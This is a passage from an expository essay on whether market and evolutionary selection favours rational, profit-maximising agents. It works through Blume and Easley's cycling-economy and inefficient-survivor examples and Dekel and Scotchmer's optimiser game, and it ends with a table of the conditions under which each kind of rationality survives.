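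The result also depends on how final bankruptcy is. If refinancing is cheap, a profit-maximising firm can return to its investors whenever it runs out of cash. Dutta and Radner argued that the owners would eventually give up if each refinancing were more expensive than the last. They also accepted that a takeover might remove a manager who kept too much cash. If anyone could instantly copy the most productive firm, investors would finance only profit maximisers.

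### An economy of maximisers that never settles down

In 1957 the economist Tjalling Koopmans objected to using selection to justify models that assume profit maximisation. If selection is the basis for economists' belief in profit maximisation, Koopmans argued, "we should postulate that basis itself and not the profit maximization" (quoted in Blume and Easley). That is, economists should model the process of selection and work out what behaviour it produces.

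In work that began by 1964, Sidney Winter argued that profit-maximising firms come to dominate the market because their retained earnings grow fastest. As Blume and Easley explain, the version that Winter later developed with Richard Nelson holds prices fixed and gives every firm the same technology, so the same decision rule is always the most profitable. But Nelson and Winter recognised that in general the profitability ranking of rules "may not be invariant with respect to market conditions". A rule may earn high profits while few firms use it, then low profits once those firms have grown and changed the prices. Their book, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), describes firms that follow rules and search for better ones, rather than concentrating on industry equilibrium.

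Blume and Easley (2002) let prices respond to what firms produce. Their model has no uncertainty, and at first each firm can expand only by reinvesting its own earnings. They found that, among firms with the same technology and equally patient owners, only profit maximisers survive. The economy may never settle into a stable state, but if it does, that state is the standard competitive equilibrium.

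In one of their examples, two profit-maximising firms buy the same input. The first firm turns one unit of it into one unit of good x and 0.1 units of good y, while the second turns one unit into one unit of y and almost no x. Consumers want to use the two goods together, like printers and ink. If the first firm has too much capital, it produces so much x that the price of x collapses and the firm makes a loss. The second firm makes a large profit, reinvests it, and produces too much y in the next period.

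These swings die out if consumers can easily substitute one good for the other. They continue for ever if the elasticity of substitution is below about 0.4, meaning that a 10 per cent fall in the price of x relative to y raises people's use of x relative to y by less than about 4 per cent. The table shows the results of Blume and Easley's equations for an elasticity of one third.

| | First firm's share of capital | Output of x | Output of y |
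|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | 54% | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Odd periods | 79% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Even periods | 36% | 0.36 | 0.68 |

For consumers, the odd periods are as bad as losing 27 per cent of the equilibrium quantity of both goods, and the even periods are as bad as losing 15 per cent. Both firms maximise profit throughout. If the goods are even harder to substitute, the cycles become longer and eventually chaotic.

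Selection can even eliminate the efficient firms. In another example, four firms can make the following amounts from one unit of input:

| Firm | Output of x | Output of y | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

Firms 3 and 4 waste input. For instance, firms 1 and 2 could split one unit of input and produce 0.3 of x and 0.76 of y, which is more than firm 4 makes. But in Blume and Easley's simulations, firm 4 survives when the elasticity is below about 0.36, and only firms 3 and 4 survive when it is below about 0.12.

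The last column of the table suggests why. Capital compounds, so a firm's long-run growth depends on the product of its growth in good and bad periods. In the extreme case where only x has value in one period and only y in the next, a firm's growth over the two periods is proportional to its output of x times its output of y. Firms 3 and 4 do better because their output is more balanced. They gain from hedging, as Cooper's mixed rabbit population does, but here the market causes the fluctuations.

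Even a large newcomer may be unable to correct this. In Blume and Easley's simulation of an economy that contained only firms 3 and 4, an entrepreneur who entered with firm 1's technology and a third of all the capital lost everything. A merger of firms 1 and 2 would solve the problem, because the merged firm could divide its capital efficiently and would then drive out the other two.

One objection is that investors could move their money before a firm overproduces. Blume and Easley agreed that if all investors foresee prices correctly, the economy is efficient. But in that case nobody ever finances an inefficient firm, so the economy is efficient from the first day and its efficiency is not a result of selection.

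If some investors are wrong, whether inefficient firms survive depends on whether the people who finance them do. Blume and Easley gave an example with two investors. The first always expects the prices that would prevail if everybody were rational. Those forecasts are wrong because the second always puts 87.5 per cent of their money into one efficient technology and the rest into a wasteful one. Under one investment rule that fits the first investor's forecasts, that investor takes over only if they start with more than 99.94 per cent of the wealth.

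An investor who also foresaw how other people's mistakes would affect prices could do better. Such an investor would take over the market if they had logarithmic utility and were as patient as everyone else. But Blume and Easley thought that assuming such an investor exists begs the question, because they would need to know the structure of the economy and how every irrational investor in it behaves.

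### Optimisers who all respond alike

People who choose the best response to what they have seen can also fail to drive out those who use an inferior strategy. Dekel and Scotchmer (1992), in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, showed this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the payoffs are numbers of offspring. A win yields 2.35, a tie 1 and a loss 0. A fourth option, D, yields 1.1 against rock, paper or scissors but nothing against itself. Rock, paper and scissors each yield 0.1 against D.

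Playing D never makes sense. A player who picks rock, paper or scissors at random averages 1.12 against any of those three and 0.1 against D, which is more than D earns in every case.

Suppose some players always play D, while others are optimisers who choose the best response to what the population did last time. The optimisers all see the same history, so they all make the same choice. If they all played rock in the last round, they all switch to paper, and then tie with each other instead of winning. When half the population plays D, the average payoffs are

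D player: ½ × 1.1 + ½ × 0 = 0.55

optimiser: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55

The population stays at this even split. If there were more optimisers, D players would meet them more often and have more offspring than the optimisers, and if there were fewer, the optimisers would have more.

These optimisers do worse because they all make the same choice, as Kuhle's maximisers do, although no outside event strikes them. A player who picked rock, paper or scissors at random would average 0.61 in this population and outbreed both groups. Dekel and Scotchmer also proved that strategies like D disappear if players inherit randomised strategies and every possible mixture is present at the start.

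The optimisers are naive because they expect everyone else to repeat the last round. A player who realised the others were about to switch to paper would choose scissors. The example shows that one plausible form of optimising can fail to take over, but it doesn't show how players with more foresight would do.

### What still supports the assumption

Many economists care more about prices and total output than about how any particular firm or investor makes decisions. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a special issue of *Strategy Science*, interprets Alchian with the same focus, so that economic theory describes how markets select firms and need not predict what each firm will do. In Alchian's example of rising wages, the theory is right about the industry's use of labour even though no owner changes anything.

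Accurate prices also do not require every trader to be rational. In Massari's large economy, lucky traders with fixed beliefs can set the right prices for the next draw, and in Dindo and Massari's model, opposite errors can nearly cancel. This matters because, as Kogan and colleagues note, the idea that markets eventually remove the influence of poor forecasters is fundamental to standard asset pricing. But accurate prices give an economist no grounds for assuming that a typical investor holds a sensible portfolio, which would matter for estimating how many people would lose their savings in a crash.

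The assumption of rationality can also be defended without appealing to selection. In their 2007 survey, Blume and Easley mention that individual errors may cancel out in total supply and demand, or that people may learn to behave as the models predict. Learning from one's own results can be as slow as selection. A trader who observes one outcome a year would need several hundred years of records to reliably detect an error of five percentage points. But people can also learn from others' records, or from small decisions they repeat every day, and may then correct a mistake long before selection removes those who make it.

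Learning could also replace the maximisers whom selection removes. Suppose technology A fails once a century on average in Kuhle's model, and each year 1% of the other entrepreneurs learn to choose A every time. Maximisers would again make up at least half of the population within 69 years of a disaster, unless A failed again in the meantime. An economist observing this economy would usually find many of them. For ordinary decisions with frequent feedback, evidence about how people learn is therefore a better reason to assume rationality than selection is. It is a weaker reason for rare disasters, because people get little practice and those who choose wrongly may not survive to learn.

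Finally, models of rational choice usually give definite predictions. An economist who knows what people want and believe can use such a model to predict how they will respond to a new tax or a change in prices. How useful this is depends on how much the economist knows about their beliefs.

### Can irrational behaviour be an equally good benchmark?

Kuhle thought that selection could supply a benchmark as definite as rationality. In his model it eventually does, because the survivors' behaviour narrows to probability matching, which an economist can predict as precisely as maximising behaviour.

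The prediction requires more information, however. Suppose A is the right choice 60 per cent of the time. Someone who maximises their own chance of survival always chooses A, and the economist needs to know nothing else about the risk. What selection favours depends on how severe the risk is and who shares it:

| Risk | How often the favoured type chooses A |
|---|---|
| Shared, and the wrong choice leaves no offspring | 60% |
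| Shared, and the wrong choice leaves a tenth as many offspring | 62% |
| Shared, and the wrong choice leaves more than two-thirds as many | 100% |
| Private | 100% |

The economist would also need to know which types were present at the start, how closely offspring's behaviour matches their parents', and whether enough time has passed for one rule to take over. Biologists can measure some of this in bacteria, but it would be very hard to measure for business habits.

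In other models, more than one rule can survive selection. In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm has some chance of lasting forever under any steady payout below its average earnings, so an economist cannot predict the payout from survival alone.

The log growth rate may be a more general benchmark than survival or probability matching. Blume and Easley conjectured, but did not prove, that when firms face uncertainty and grow by reinvesting their earnings, selection favours the decision rules with the highest expected log revenue. If the conjecture holds, economists could derive the firm's objective from a model of selection instead of assuming it, as Koopmans advised.

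### Which kinds of rationality selection supports

The answer depends on what "rational" means and on the risks and markets that agents face.

| Meaning of "rational" | Selection can favour it when | It can fail when |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising one's own chance of survival | Each agent faces a separate risk, and bolder agents gain no extra growth | One event kills everyone who made the same choice, or bolder types multiply faster |
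| Maximising expected offspring | Risks are private, and offspring do not inherit their parents' luck | Risks are shared, or luck runs in families |
| Maximising profit | There is no uncertainty, owners are equally patient, and competing firms have the same technology | Earnings are uncertain and bankruptcy is final, or price swings favour a less efficient technology |
| Maximising expected utility with any consistent beliefs | The agent's beliefs, patience and attitude to risk happen to produce fast enough growth | Rivals have more accurate beliefs or save more |
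| Maximising expected utility with correct beliefs | Markets are complete, traders are finite in number and equally patient, and total consumption is bounded | Markets are incomplete, rivals are more patient, or the economy grows and attitudes to risk differ |
| Maximising expected relative offspring | Agents can tell what share of the population is making each choice | Agents do not know what others are choosing |
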